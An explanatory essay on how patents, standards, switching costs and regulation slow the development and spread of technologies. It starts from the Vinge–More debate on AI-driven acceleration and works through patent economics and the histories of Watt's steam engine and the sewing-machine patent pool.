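# Patents, standards and institutional lock-in as limits on the speed of technological change

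## What can slow a technology down after it has been invented?

A new technology has little effect until firms turn it into a product and buyers find it worth having. Along the way, a patent owner may refuse a licence, the product may not fit an existing standard, a factory may be full of older machines with years of life left in them, or a regulator may not yet have given approval. Such obstacles are called frictions, a term that covers anything, other than a technical limit, that delays or diverts the improvement or use of a technology. Economists and historians have argued for decades about how much frictions matter, and the disagreement is clearest in an exchange about machine intelligence from the 1990s.

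### Vinge, More and the speed of change

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Humans can adapt thousands of times faster than animals, which depend on natural selection, because humans can try things out in their heads. By analogy, Vinge argued, machines that ran such trials even faster would speed up progress again. Part of that progress would be building better machines, so each round would take less time than the one before. Vinge called the result an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

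Vernor Vinge doubted that law or custom could do much to slow technology. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a society which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. But he conceded in passing that without superhuman intelligence, the world would end up with "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998, the philosopher Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive at some point, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence could not change the world alone. It would need a great deal of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at the pace of those slower organisations. It would also have to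 run experiments and wait for the results, and physical changes would take time unless advanced robotics or nanotechnology came first. As evidence, he noted that companies had used computers for decades, but productivity had visibly improved only in the few years before he wrote, as firms rebuilt their procedures around the machines. He concluded that progress would accelerate without anything like a vertical leap, because economic forces and institutions resist change.

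Some delays are unavoidable. If a chemical reaction or a clinical outcome takes six months to appear, it takes six months whoever owns the laboratory. Other delays come from money, permission and the habits of organisations, which people could arrange differently. More did not distinguish between these two kinds of delay, and neither does much later writing on the subject.

Vinge replied to his commentators that he still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He granted that advanced regions had sometimes suffered from their investment in obsolete infrastructure, which they were reluctant to scrap, while regions that were behind could go straight to the newest kind. But he doubted that this would matter much over the following thirty years. He expected the new technologies to be so superior and so easy to install that people would have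 to adopt them even after investing enormous sums in the old ones, whose owners might well see this as a disaster. He thought the most likely barrier was technical. He conjectured that his whole forecast might fail because the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold gain in hardware brings the same modest improvement.

More returned to the argument in June 2025 with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", an essay in his online newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the dispute from its origins to the present and divides its parties into "transformationalists", who think advanced AI will remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Fisher and Severini think the dispute is more about the history and nature of technological change than about the machines, and that its underlying questions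 cannot be settled by scientific proof. They may be right about forecasts that reach far into the century. More's claim about sticky institutions is easier to test, because there are records of how long economies took to absorb many earlier technologies and who obstructed them.

### From invention to general use

Invention, in the narrow sense, ends when somebody shows that a thing works. Product development makes it cheap, reliable and safe enough to sell. Diffusion is its spread through an economy, and the adoption lag is the time between the invention and its use in a given place or industry. These stages overlap. While the original is still spreading, users find faults, makers fix them, and other inventors add improvements, which economists call follow-on innovation. Diffusion also continues after the purchase. The firms in More's example had owned computers for years before they got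 much out of them.

Patents slow a technology most directly during product development and follow-on innovation, when a firm discovers that someone else owns part of what it needs. They also slow diffusion, because a patent owner without competitors can charge more and will then sell to fewer people. But patents may speed up invention itself, since investors pay for research partly in the hope of a patent. A patent may therefore delay the use of something that would otherwise have been invented later or not at all, and any fair estimate of the delay has to account for this.

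Standards constrain designers, whose products have to fit them, and later buyers, who want a product that works with everything else. Installed equipment matters almost entirely during diffusion, because a working furnace makes a better one harder to sell but not harder to invent. Rules can slow a technology at any stage. A regulator has to approve a new medicine before it can be sold, and a law that reserves a task for a licensed profession may mean that nobody is allowed to use a finished product.

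### What patents and standards are

A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using, selling or importing an invention. It holds only in the country or region that issued it, and members of the World Trade Organization must make it available for at least twenty years from the date of the application. In return, the inventor publishes a description of how the invention works, which anyone may use freely once the term is over. A firm that patents a drug, for example, can keep copies off the market until the patent runs out and cheaper generic versions appear. Because firms apply years before their clinical trials finish, they usually have far less than twenty years of sales without competition. American and European law can add up to about five years to make up part of the loss.

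A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it does not give the owner permission to use it. Someone who patents an improved version of a patented pump may still need a licence from the owner of the original patent. If that owner grants one at a reasonable price, the patent need not delay anything. Delays can arise when the owner refuses or asks too much, or when a product needs licences from dozens of owners.

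A standard is a shared technical specification that lets products or users work together. For example, printers, folders and filing cabinets are all built for a standard size of office paper, so a buyer of paper doesn't need to know who made the printer. Some standards are legally binding, while others are only common practice. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways that products come to work together. Buyers and makers may choose independently and happen to converge, negotiate in a standard-setting organisation, or follow one powerful firm. They may also do without agreement by using converters, such as travellers' plug adapters, or by "multi-homing", which is using several incompatible systems side by side.

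The ways of reaching a standard differ in how long they take and how likely they are to end in agreement. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, notes that reaching a standard by consensus can be "painfully slow" when the parties would each prefer a different one. An industry can lose time before a standard exists, while everyone waits to see which design will win, and again many years later, when newcomers have to fit the old standard.

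### Why users stay where they are

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The telephone is the usual example, since a phone is more useful to its owner with every friend who gets one. Klemperer calls this a direct network effect. In an indirect network effect, the benefit comes through a related market. The owner of a games console gains little directly from other owners, but a console with many owners attracts more games. Because of these effects, buyers want to join whichever network they think others will join, so the network they expect to win tends to win.

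A switching cost is what a user must spend or lose to move from one technology or supplier to another. For example, a customer who changes banks to earn better interest has to redirect a salary and a dozen standing payments. Learning unfamiliar software is also a switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish switching costs, which arise when a buyer wants his own purchases to be compatible with one another over time, from network effects, which arise when he wants to be compatible with other people.

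An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and benefits. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, and the British and the French drive on different sides because of what earlier travellers did. Studying today's cars and roads would not reveal this reason. Path dependence need not be harmful, since a country that ended up on the left by accident has lost nothing except some convenience at borders.

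Lock-in is a state in which users stay with a technology because leaving it takes too much money or effort, or requires others to leave too. Suppose a hundred colleagues use one messaging app, and each gets one unit of value for every other person he can reach on it, or 99 units. A better app appears that gives 1.2 units per person. If everyone moved, each would get about 119. But the first person to move would reach nobody and get nothing, and moving is not worthwhile until 46 others have moved. Each colleague can therefore have good reason to stay, even if all of them know the new app is better.

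The calculation assumes that nobody can use two apps at once. In practice people install both, which weakens the lock-in. Farrell and Klemperer write that lock-in is "seldom absolute". A rival can offer low introductory prices to win over the first users, and a group can sometimes agree to move together. In 1967, the whole of Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single September morning. The switch took years of preparation and a government able to order it, which is why such moves are rare.

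### Delay, slower progress, diversion and blockage

A friction can slow a technology down in several senses, with very different consequences. Suppose a technology's performance improves by 10% a year, but a legal dispute stops all work on it for five years, after which improvement resumes at the same rate. This is a one-off delay. The technology stays five years behind where it would have been, and at any later date its performance would have been about 1.6 times as high without the dispute.

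Now suppose that instead of a stoppage, a lasting friction cuts the yearly improvement from 10% to 8%. After ten years the unhindered technology would be only 1.2 times as good as the hindered one, a smaller loss than in the first case. The two losses are equal after 26 years. After fifty years the unhindered technology would be 2.5 times as good, and the gap keeps widening. Someone with only the first ten years of data could easily think the lasting friction was the less serious of the two. A single patent that expires resembles the one-off delay. The lower rate is a better description if every new generation of a product has to begin with a fresh round of negotiation among patent owners. The difference matters most for whether frictions could prevent explosive growth.

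A friction can also change the direction of progress without changing its speed. Since the end of 2024, the European Union has required new phones to have a USB-C charging port. A firm with an idea for a better plug now has little reason to pursue it, and more reason to work on wireless charging or on faster charging through the same port. Engineers do as much work as before, but on different problems. Whether users lose from this depends on how good the plug would have been, which nobody will find out. Diversion is hard to measure because products that were never developed have no sales figures.

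A permanent block is the rarest of these effects and the hardest to establish, because it has to hold in every country forever. American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and for half a century the ban must have looked permanent to anyone who wanted to build supersonic aircraft for domestic routes. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it, which would make the ban a very long delay rather than a permanent block.

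Vinge argues that competition will keep a technology from being blocked, since somebody will probably go ahead where the prize is large. This is a good argument against blockage, but it leaves open how long the technology might be delayed, and More's case requires only enough delay to make change gradual rather than sudden. More's claim is also ambiguous, because "stickiness" could mean that institutions hold each new technology back once, by some years, or that they keep the rate of change down for as long as they last. His main example, the business computer, fits the first reading rather better, since the productivity gains did arrive.

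### When waiting is sensible

A technology's slow spread is, by itself, poor evidence that something is obstructing it. Suppose a workshop could buy a machine for 100 that would save it 15 a year, while the price of such machines is falling by 20% a year. By waiting a year, the workshop forgoes 15 in savings but pays 20 less for the machine. The price is then 80 and will fall by another 16 over the next year, so it is worth waiting again. After two years the price is 64 and the next fall will be less than 13, so the workshop buys, although nothing prevented it from buying earlier. Buyers may also have good reason to wait if the first models are unreliable, the old machine still does the job, or the new one suits large firms long before it suits small ones.

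The S-shaped curve of adoption, slow at first, then steep, then flat, reveals little about causes. It can also mislead people about how far a technology will spread. Fisher and Severini recall that the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted such a curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States, internet use has since passed 90%. Someone who trusted the curve might have looked for a permanent barrier keeping the last quarter of the population offline, when those people were just adopting the internet later.

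Users can also switch too soon. Klemperer notes that where network effects are strong, theory allows for both "excess inertia", in which people keep an old technology longer than is good for them as a group, and "excess momentum", in which they rush to a new one and strand those who stay behind. A long adoption lag is consistent with either, or with neither. To tell whether a patent, standard or rule slowed a technology down, one needs to know what the same inventors and buyers would have done without it. The closest approximation usually comes from a comparison, for instance with a country where the patent did not apply, or with the same industry in the years after it expired.

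## How can a patent slow the inventions that build on it?

A patent owner recovers the cost of research by charging others to use the invention, including inventors who want to improve it. Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, argued that almost all progress in high technology builds on earlier inventions. Economists had mostly studied patents as if each invention stood alone, and so saw the main harm as a higher price until the patent expired. When inventions build on one another, patent law has to reward early inventors for what they make possible and still leave enough reward for later ones.

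Suppose an invention costs 8 to develop and earns only 5, but makes possible an improvement that costs 6 and is worth another 10. A single firm would develop both, since together they are worth 15 and cost 14. If a different firm makes the improvement, the first inventor needs at least 3 of the 4 that it yields after costs. With less, he loses money and will not develop the invention; if he takes more than 4, the improver loses money. A patent rule that burdens improvers may therefore also be needed to make the first invention worth developing. Green and Scotchmer (1995), in *On the Division of Profit in Sequential Innovation*, considered two ways of getting more of the profit to the first inventor: broadening his patent, or letting the two firms make agreements. They found that in general he cannot receive all of it, and that patents should therefore last longer when different firms take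 the successive steps than when one firm takes them all.

### Hold-up and the timing of a licence

Whether a patent stops an improvement depends partly on when the patent owner and the improver negotiate. Suppose the same improvement is worth 10 and costs 6 to develop, and the two sides split evenly whatever value they are negotiating over. If the improver does the research first and asks for a licence afterwards, he has already spent the 6 when they divide the full 10, so he gets 5 and loses 1. An improver who expects this does not invest, and the patent owner gets nothing either. If they negotiate before the research begins, they divide the surplus of 4. The improver pays a fee of 2, and both gain 2.

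Hold-up means demanding a higher price from someone who has already made an investment he cannot recover. In this example, it prevents any improvement that costs between 5 and 10, even though all of these are worth making. Improvements that cost less than 5 still go ahead.

An early patent can stop worthwhile improvements because its owner and the improver often fail to agree on a licence beforehand. If they bargained efficiently, the patent need not stop any of them. An improver who has only an idea must describe it to get a licence, and the owner may then develop it without the improver. The two may also disagree about how much of the value comes from the original and how much from the improvement. If there are several owners, each has a reason to sign last, when the improver has the most to lose.

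Sometimes an improver does not know there is a patent owner to bargain with. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro, 2001) describes a manufacturer that is already mass-producing a product when someone else receives a patent on one of the product's features. With earlier notice, the manufacturer could easily have designed around the patent, so the patented idea is worth little to it. Now it would have to redesign the product and disrupt production, and the patent owner can ask a court to shut it down. The owner can therefore charge for the cost of redesign and disruption as well as for the idea. This threat has since weakened, because the United States now publishes most patent applications after eighteen months and its Supreme Court ended the nearly automatic court orders against infringers in 2006.

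### One owner or many rivals?

In *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, the law professor Edmund Kitch (1977) argued that control by one owner could make improving an invention more efficient. He compared patents with mining claims in the American West, where a prospector who found signs of ore on public land could claim the exclusive right to dig there before anyone knew whether a mine would be profitable. Similarly, an inventor can patent a copying machine that makes only poor copies, and anyone who later builds a good one on the same principle will need a licence. Kitch called the opportunity to develop such an invention a "prospect". If nobody owns a prospect, several firms may explore it secretly, and each may repeat failures that the others never reported. An owner can divide up the work and pass on the results, because outsiders will not invest much before coming to terms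 with him.

Kitch supported this "prospect theory" with a list of inventions that were patentable long before they were commercial products. By his dates, the zip fastener was patentable in 1891 and became a product in 1923, while xerography was patentable in 1937 and became a product in 1950. Coordination would be useful during these gaps. But American patents then lasted seventeen years, so a patent from 1891 would have expired about fifteen years before the zip reached the market. For inventions that slow, the patent expires too early for its owner to coordinate development as Kitch hoped.

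Merges and Nelson (1990), in *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope*, replied that the greater danger was "underfishing", in which a single owner leaves most of the possible improvements untried. An owner without rivals is under less pressure to improve the technology. A firm that is good at one version of a technology also tends to overlook the others, and because nobody knows in advance which improvements are possible, it helps to have many people trying different approaches. In principle the owner could license others to do this work, but Merges and Nelson found no case in which the holder of a broad patent had used tailored licences to coordinate other people's research. In early radio, for example, the Marconi company's patent on a two-element vacuum tube also covered Lee De Forest's much better three-element tube. Neither side would license the other, and for a time nobody used the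 better tube.

Merges and Nelson conceded that rivalry wastes effort and that the few industries they studied might be unrepresentative. They also limited their argument to "cumulative" technologies, such as cars and computers, in which each advance builds on many others. A broad patent on a safety razor does little harm to inventors of anything else. Even for cumulative technologies they wanted to keep patents, and asked only that officials and courts use any discretion the law leaves them to favour competition in improvements.

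Merges and Nelson emphasise neglected improvements, while the other side emphasises duplicated research. Duplicated research makes progress more expensive but not necessarily slower, and may make it faster if one of the duplicates succeeds early. A neglected improvement arrives late or not at all. Merges and Nelson therefore have the better argument on speed wherever it is hard to foresee who will make the next advance.

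### When an inventor gains from imitation

Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, went further and asked whether inventors themselves might be better off without patents. In their model, two firms pursue the same invention by different routes, so together they are more likely to find it than either is alone. In this example, one firm has a 50% chance of finding it and the two together have a 75% chance. Without patents, each can copy whatever the other finds, and the example assumes they share the profit equally. If the invention is a stand-alone one worth 100, a firm that works alone can expect 50, before the cost of research. With a rival who also does research, it can expect only half of 75, or 37.5, so it would rather have no rival.

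The result changes if each invention makes the next one possible and the series ends at the first failure. A lone firm can then expect 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which adds up to one invention. Two firms can expect 0.75 + 0.5625 and so on, which adds up to three. Half the profit on three inventions is more than all the profit on one, so the firm gains from having a rival who copies it. In general, if p₁ is the chance of success with one firm and p₂ the chance with two, a firm that splits the profit equally with a rival is better off than it would be alone when p₂ is greater than 2p₁/(1 + p₁), which is about 67% in this example.

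A patent owner who could profit from licensing a rival may still shut him out, Bessen and Maskin argue, because the owner does not know the rival's costs. Suppose the next invention, and everything that follows from it, is worth 100 to the owner. A rival's research raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, which is worth 25. Four rivals in five can do this research at no extra cost, but for the fifth it costs 10. If the owner charges 25 for a licence, four in five accept, and he earns 20 on average. If he charges 15, all of them accept, but he earns only 15. So he charges 25, and one time in five he shuts out a rival who would have added 25 at a cost of 10. Without a patent that rival would have gone ahead, because his half of the 25 would have exceeded his cost of 10. This can happen at every later step, so the loss is more like a lower rate of progress than a single delay.

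These results depend on the assumptions. If most rivals have high costs, the patent owner earns more by charging the low fee, nearly everyone gets a licence, and patents give the better result. The results also require that valuable inventions be common enough and that imitators need time or special skills, because the inventor would make no profit if anyone could copy instantly. The model suits software better than medicines, because the maker of an identical pill adds no new line of research. Bessen and Maskin note that the firms that acquired the most American software patents reduced their research spending relative to sales, which fits the model but could have other causes.

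Cooter and Hacohen (2020), in *Progress in the Useful Arts*, propose making patents strong against people who use an invention to make or consume things and weak against people who use it to invent. But most improvers eventually want to sell something that contains the original invention, so they need more than permission to do research.

### How patents can help later inventors

Gallini (2002), in *The Economics of Patents*, treats disclosure as a separate reason for having patents, since inventors might otherwise keep their methods secret. Bessen and Maskin doubt that disclosure matters much. They argue that firms patent mainly what they could not have kept secret anyway, and they cite surveys in which firms seldom found published patents a valuable source of technical information. Disclosure probably matters more for a process hidden inside a factory than for a product that a competitor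 can buy and take apart.

Patents can also make it easier to sell an idea. A buyer will not pay for a secret without knowing what it is, but once he knows, he may be able to use it without paying. A patent lets the inventor explain the invention and still own it. Kitch cites a count of 45 technology licences, of which only eight relied on trade secrets alone. The same protection helps the inventor approach a bank, a supplier or a manufacturer. It also protects investment in the expensive work between a first patent and a finished product, much of which may produce nothing patentable. Without the original patent, a competitor could wait for someone else to pay for that work and then copy the result.

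Finally, a patent gives competitors a reason to find another way of doing the same thing. Kitch thought much of this effort was wasted. If a patented process costs 10 per unit plus a royalty of 4, a competitor gains by developing a substitute that costs 12 per unit, although society then uses more resources to make the same product. But the substitute may have more room for improvement than the patented process. In that case, the patent has diverted research rather than slowed it, and has encouraged the variety that Merges and Nelson wanted.

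### Many patents on one product

When a product needs licenses from several patent owners, their fees add up, which is called royalty stacking. The total can exceed what a single owner of all the patents would charge.

In a simple model, a product costs nothing to make, and competing manufacturers sell it for the sum of its licence fees. At price P, buyers take a quantity Q = 1 − P. Each of N owners has one patent that the product needs and sets a fee, r, without consulting the others. If one owner raises his fee slightly, he gains the increase on all 1 − P units sold, but sales fall by the same small amount and he loses r on each lost sale. The two effects balance when r = 1 − P. This holds for every owner, so the fees are equal and P = Nr. Then r = 1 − Nr, so each owner charges 1/(N + 1) and the price is N/(N + 1).

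With four owners, each charges 0.2. The price is 0.8, buyers take 0.2 units, and the owners earn 0.16 in total. A single owner would charge 0.5, sell 0.5 units and earn 0.25. The four owners could do the same by forming a patent pool, which licenses all their patents as one package. Everyone would gain, including the buyers. Owners who set their fees separately charge more because each ignores the fees that the others lose when he raises his own. For the same reason, the pool needs a binding contract. If the other three each charged 0.125, the fourth could increase his income from 0.0625 to about 0.098 by raising his fee from 0.125 to about 0.31.

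The French economist Augustin Cournot worked out the principle in 1838 for a brass maker who had to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. Shapiro applies it to patents and shows that N separate owners produce a markup N times the monopoly level. The price need not be N times as high, because the formula divides N by the percentage fall in sales that a 1% price rise would cause, and that percentage usually grows as the price rises. In one example, four owners raise the price by 60%. Having to pay several licence fees also reduces the return on designing new products, so some that would have been profitable with one licence never appear.

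Shapiro popularised the term "patent thicket" for overlapping patents, held by several owners, that a company must get through to sell a product. In 1998 alone, the United States granted nearly 5,000 patents related to microprocessors. The same year, the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in *Science* of a "tragedy of the anticommons" in biomedical research. An anticommons is a resource that lies idle because too many people can forbid its use, whereas a commons, such as a fishing ground, is overused because too many people can use it. If ten owners must all agree and each is 90% likely to do so independently, the chance of getting all ten permissions is about 35%. However, *Whither the Research Anticommons?*, a review written nearly sixteen years later, found that the predicted anticommons had not appeared to any significant extent.

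Companies may avoid some of the delay by pooling patents that block one another. In the 1990s, nine patent holders formed a pool for MPEG-2, a standard for compressing video, and planned to have an independent expert check that each patent in the pool was essential to the standard. The check matters because a pool of competing patents would raise prices instead of lowering them. In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission challenged a pool between Summit and VisX, two makers of lasers for eye surgery, arguing that they should have been competing. The companies replied that each had patents that blocked the other. They settled and dissolved the pool.

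Large companies often prefer cross-licences, in which each lets the other use its patents. Shapiro, who had worked for Intel, reports that such agreements were normal among makers of microprocessors and argues that they let engineers design freely. The industry's rapid progress suggests that a patent thicket need not stop a technology when the main firms all have patents to trade. A new company with no patents has less to offer, and cross-licences among established firms may add to its disadvantage.

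### Patents on standards

A standard-essential patent covers a method that anyone following a given standard must use. Before a committee settles on a standard, its members can often choose between several methods. If one method saves manufacturers $1 per device compared with the next best, the patent's owner cannot reasonably ask for more than $1 per device. Once the standard includes that method, a device without it may not work with other devices, so the patent's owner can demand much of the profit on every device sold. Adopting the standard can create this hold-up even if the patented method is only slightly better than the alternatives.

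To prevent this, standard-setting organisations typically require participants to promise licences on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Shapiro points out that many organisations avoided specifying the terms because they feared that competition authorities would treat an agreement on royalties as price-fixing. It was also unclear whether "reasonable" referred to the patent's value before the committee chose the standard or afterwards, when the owner could ask for far more. Courts have since had to set some rates themselves, as an English judge did in 2017 in a dispute between Unwired Planet and Huawei over mobile-phone patents. The promise also binds only those who make it, so a company may stay away from the committee, hoping the standard will infringe its patent, and then charge whatever it can get.

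## Did famous patents delay steam power, sewing machines and aircraft?

Critics of patents often cite James Watt's steam engine, the early sewing machine and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. In each case, the owner of a patent that rivals found hard to avoid spent years enforcing it in court. Historians disagree about whether the patents held the technology back.

### Watt's steam engine

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, leaving a vacuum, and outside air pressure pushed the piston in. The engine burned a lot of coal because each stroke cooled the cylinder, which then had to be reheated. Watt kept the cylinder hot by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. He patented this "separate condenser" in 1769, when patents lasted fourteen years, but he had no successful large engine until late 1774. In 1775, soon after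 Watt became partners with the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, Parliament extended the patent to 1800.

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argued in a 2003 lecture that Watt's patent had delayed the Industrial Revolution by as much as two decades. Boldrin and Levine (2008) were more cautious in *James Watt*. They asked whether Watt's use of the law had set it back "by a decade or two", and estimated in a note that the high-pressure steam engine, and the economic growth it brought, had arrived about sixteen years late. They object most to the 1775 extension of the patent, because the invention already existed and the extension could not have encouraged it. By one estimate, the business had also broken even by 1783, when the original patent would have expired. But the invention still had to be developed into a product. Boulton put his money into that work at about the time of the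 extension, and he might have invested less with only eight years to earn it back.

Boldrin and Levine also compare the growth of British steam power before and after 1800, but their figures imply similar percentage growth in both periods. By their figures, Britain added about 750 horsepower a year while the patent lasted and more than 4,000 a year over the following thirty years. The total rises from about 5,000 horsepower in 1760, nine years before the patent, to 35,000 in 1800, and their later figures imply about 165,000 in 1830. That is growth of about 5.0% a year before 1800 and 5.3% a year afterwards. Britain added more horsepower each year after 1800 mainly because it already had more.

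Fuel efficiency is better evidence. Engineers measured it by an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. The figures below come from *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) and an engineer's treatise, *The Cornish Pumping Engine* (Pole, 1844).

| Year | Engines | Duty, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| 1772 | Best Newcomen engine | 9.5 |
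| 1793 | Average of 17 Watt engines in Cornwall | 19.6 |
| 1821 | Average in Cornwall | 28 |
| 1821 | Best in Cornwall | 47 |
| 1844 | Average in Cornwall | over 50 |
| 1844 | Best in Cornwall | over 100 |

Watt's engine did about twice as much work per bushel of coal as the best engine before it. Watt calculated that later changes would raise the duty to 26 million, but a nineteenth-century account quoted by Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, found no record of an engine that had achieved this. By 1798 the average duty in Cornwall had fallen below its 1793 level. The large gains came after the patent expired, which fits Boldrin and Levine's argument, but they did not come immediately.

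Nuvolari's history of the Cornish mines helps explain the gap. Cornwall's copper and tin mines had to import coal by sea from Wales, so they had good reason to want efficient engines. Boulton and Watt charged each mine a yearly royalty equal to a third of what it saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. On the figures in the table, a Watt engine burned about 48% as much coal as the best Newcomen engine, and with the royalty added it cost about 66% as much to run. Mine owners came to resent the royalty, but the engine still saved them money. Within about twelve years Watt engines had replaced all the older ones in the district, so the patent did little to slow their spread, at least in Cornwall.

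Watt's patent on the separate condenser obstructed other inventors. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower patented a compound engine, in which steam expanded in one cylinder and then in a second, larger one. His engine needed a separate condenser, which Boulton and Watt refused to license. Other Cornish engineers built engines without permission and challenged Watt's patent in court, but the judges upheld it in 1799. The compound engine made little progress until Arthur Woolf revived it in 1804. Even the economist Frederic Scherer, whom Boldrin and Levine describe as a supporter of patents, concluded that the refusal to license had "clearly retarded" improvements. The loss may have been small at first, though, because the low steam pressures of the 1780s left little energy for the second cylinder to extract.

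Watt also had to work around another inventor's patent. To turn a wheel, a steam engine had to convert the piston's back-and-forth motion into rotation, and James Pickard had patented the use of a crank for this. Watt designed a set of gears instead, which Boldrin and Levine describe as less efficient, and switched to the crank when Pickard's patent expired in 1794. The patent clearly diverted Watt, but it did not keep steam engines out of factories.

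After 1800, Cornish mines stopped ordering engines from Boulton and Watt. Nuvolari recounts that the mine owners were content to be free of the royalty and neglected their engines for about a decade. Efficiency should have risen quickly in those years if the patent had been the main thing holding engineers back. Improvement resumed after 1811, when a group of mine managers began to publish a monthly report on the design and duty of each engine. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure pumping engine and let others copy it. Engineers could now see which designs worked best, when theory was little help to them.

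Nuvolari calls this "collective invention" and explains why it suited Cornwall. Investors often owned shares in several mines, so they cared about the efficiency of the whole district's engines. Engineers worked on one engine at a time for whoever hired them, and good published results brought them more work. Resentment of Boulton and Watt's monopoly also made them reluctant to take out patents. Between 1750 and 1852, Cornish engineers obtained only 14 of Britain's 873 steam-engine patents. Watt's patent would have made such sharing difficult, because engineers could not have freely built on what they learned. But nobody organised the sharing until eleven years after the patent expired, so its expiry alone was not enough to start it.

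The argument about high-pressure steam is harder to settle. A high-pressure engine can be much smaller than Watt's, which made it suitable for locomotives, and it needs no condenser because it can release its used steam into the open air. Boldrin and Levine write that any better engine had to use Watt's condenser, but also that the future belonged to engines without one. They reconcile these claims by arguing that the patent covered steam engines of every kind. Watt's specification did mention engines driven by the force of steam alone. They add that Watt's firm used the patent to stop William Murdoch from developing a steam carriage in the 1780s, but Murdoch was the firm's employee, and it might have stopped him even without the patent.

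The economists George Selgin and John Turner first challenged the claim that Watt's patent delayed steam power in 2006. According to Langlois's summary of their case in *Intellectual Steam* (2010), English law did not allow anyone to patent a general idea, so Watt's rights covered only his particular device. In the 1799 case, the judge Lord Kenyon upheld the patent as one "for a manufacture", although he also complained that patents caused "great oppression" to "inferior mechanics". In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011), Selgin and Turner accept that high-pressure engines developed only after 1800 but blame other causes, including a widespread belief that the engines were too dangerous. Langlois adds that metalworking was not yet good enough for them. Selgin and Turner even suggest that the patent may have hastened the high-pressure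 engine, because Trevithick took up a supposedly obsolete idea to avoid Watt's rights.

Trevithick was experimenting with high-pressure models in the late 1790s, while the patent was still in force, which fits this suggestion. But he patented his engine in 1802, very soon after Watt's patent expired, and fear of explosions does not explain the timing. A patent can also deter people from work it does not legally cover. An engineer who had watched Hornblower lose might not have wanted to pay for a court case to find out whether Watt's patent covered high-pressure engines. The evidence is consistent with some delay, but does not support a figure as exact as sixteen years.

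Using new archival material, the legal historian Sean Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, finds that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and "ultimately willing to license" their technology. He therefore disputes the picture of them as monopolists who blocked everyone. This need not contradict Nuvolari, since a licence offered in the late 1790s would have been little use to an inventor the firm had refused in the 1780s. Bottomley (2016), in *The British patent system during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852*, shows that patents also spread technical knowledge. Watt added drawings to his specification because he had heard that courts cancelled patents with unclear descriptions. Anyone could read such documents for a small fee, and in 1785 Boulton complained that foreigners were doing so.

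Bottomley's 2021 chapter appears in *The Battle Over Patents*. In the collection's introduction, Haber and Lamoreaux (2021) criticise scholars, including Boldrin and Levine, for repeating old allegations that historians have rejected. The project behind the collection received gifts from InterDigital, Pfizer and Qualcomm, which all depend heavily on patents. These gifts do not make the archival evidence wrong, but readers should know about them.

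The weakest part of the case against Watt's patent is the claim that it delayed the Industrial Revolution as a whole. Langlois cites a calculation by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann that if Watt had never invented his engine, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower. Steam was still a small part of the economy, so even a serious delay to its improvement cannot have reduced national income much by then. The effect could have been larger later, as steam spread to factories, railways and ships. Watt's patent probably held up improvements to condensing engines in the 1780s and 1790s, and it may have discouraged work on high-pressure engines, but there is no good evidence that it delayed industrialisation by decades.

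### The sewing-machine pool

Elias Howe's American patent of 1846 covered a machine that sewed a lockstitch. A needle with its eye near the point carried one thread through the cloth, and a shuttle passed a second thread through the loop. Howe's machine could sew only short, straight seams, and hardly anyone bought it. In the early 1850s Isaac Singer and others made much better machines by adding parts such as a continuous feed for the cloth and a presser foot to hold it down. Different people held the patents on these parts, so nobody could make a good machine without infringing someone else's patent.

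Howe, who was not manufacturing machines on any scale, demanded royalties from the firms that were. In 1854 Singer agreed to pay him $15,000 and a fee on each machine, but the lawsuits among the manufacturers continued. In October 1856, with several cases about to be heard in Albany, New York, the president of one firm proposed that the companies stop suing one another and combine their patents. Howe and three manufacturers (Singer, Wheeler & Wilson, and Grover & Baker) formed the Sewing Machine Combination, the first patent pool in American history. It licensed other manufacturers, at first for $15 a machine, and lasted until 1877.

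The law professor Adam Mossoff (2011), in *The Rise and Fall of the First American Patent Thicket*, treats this as an early example of nearly everything people now complain about in patents, including overlapping patents, a patent owner who made no products, and many lawsuits. He emphasises that the patent owners resolved the dispute themselves, without a new law forcing them to. Sales then grew very quickly. Wheeler & Wilson made 1,171 machines in 1855 and 21,306 in 1859. The settlement was one reason, but machines were also improving, and Singer began to sell on instalments in 1856. If the lawsuits delayed the sewing machine, they did so for only a few years, while it was still becoming practical.

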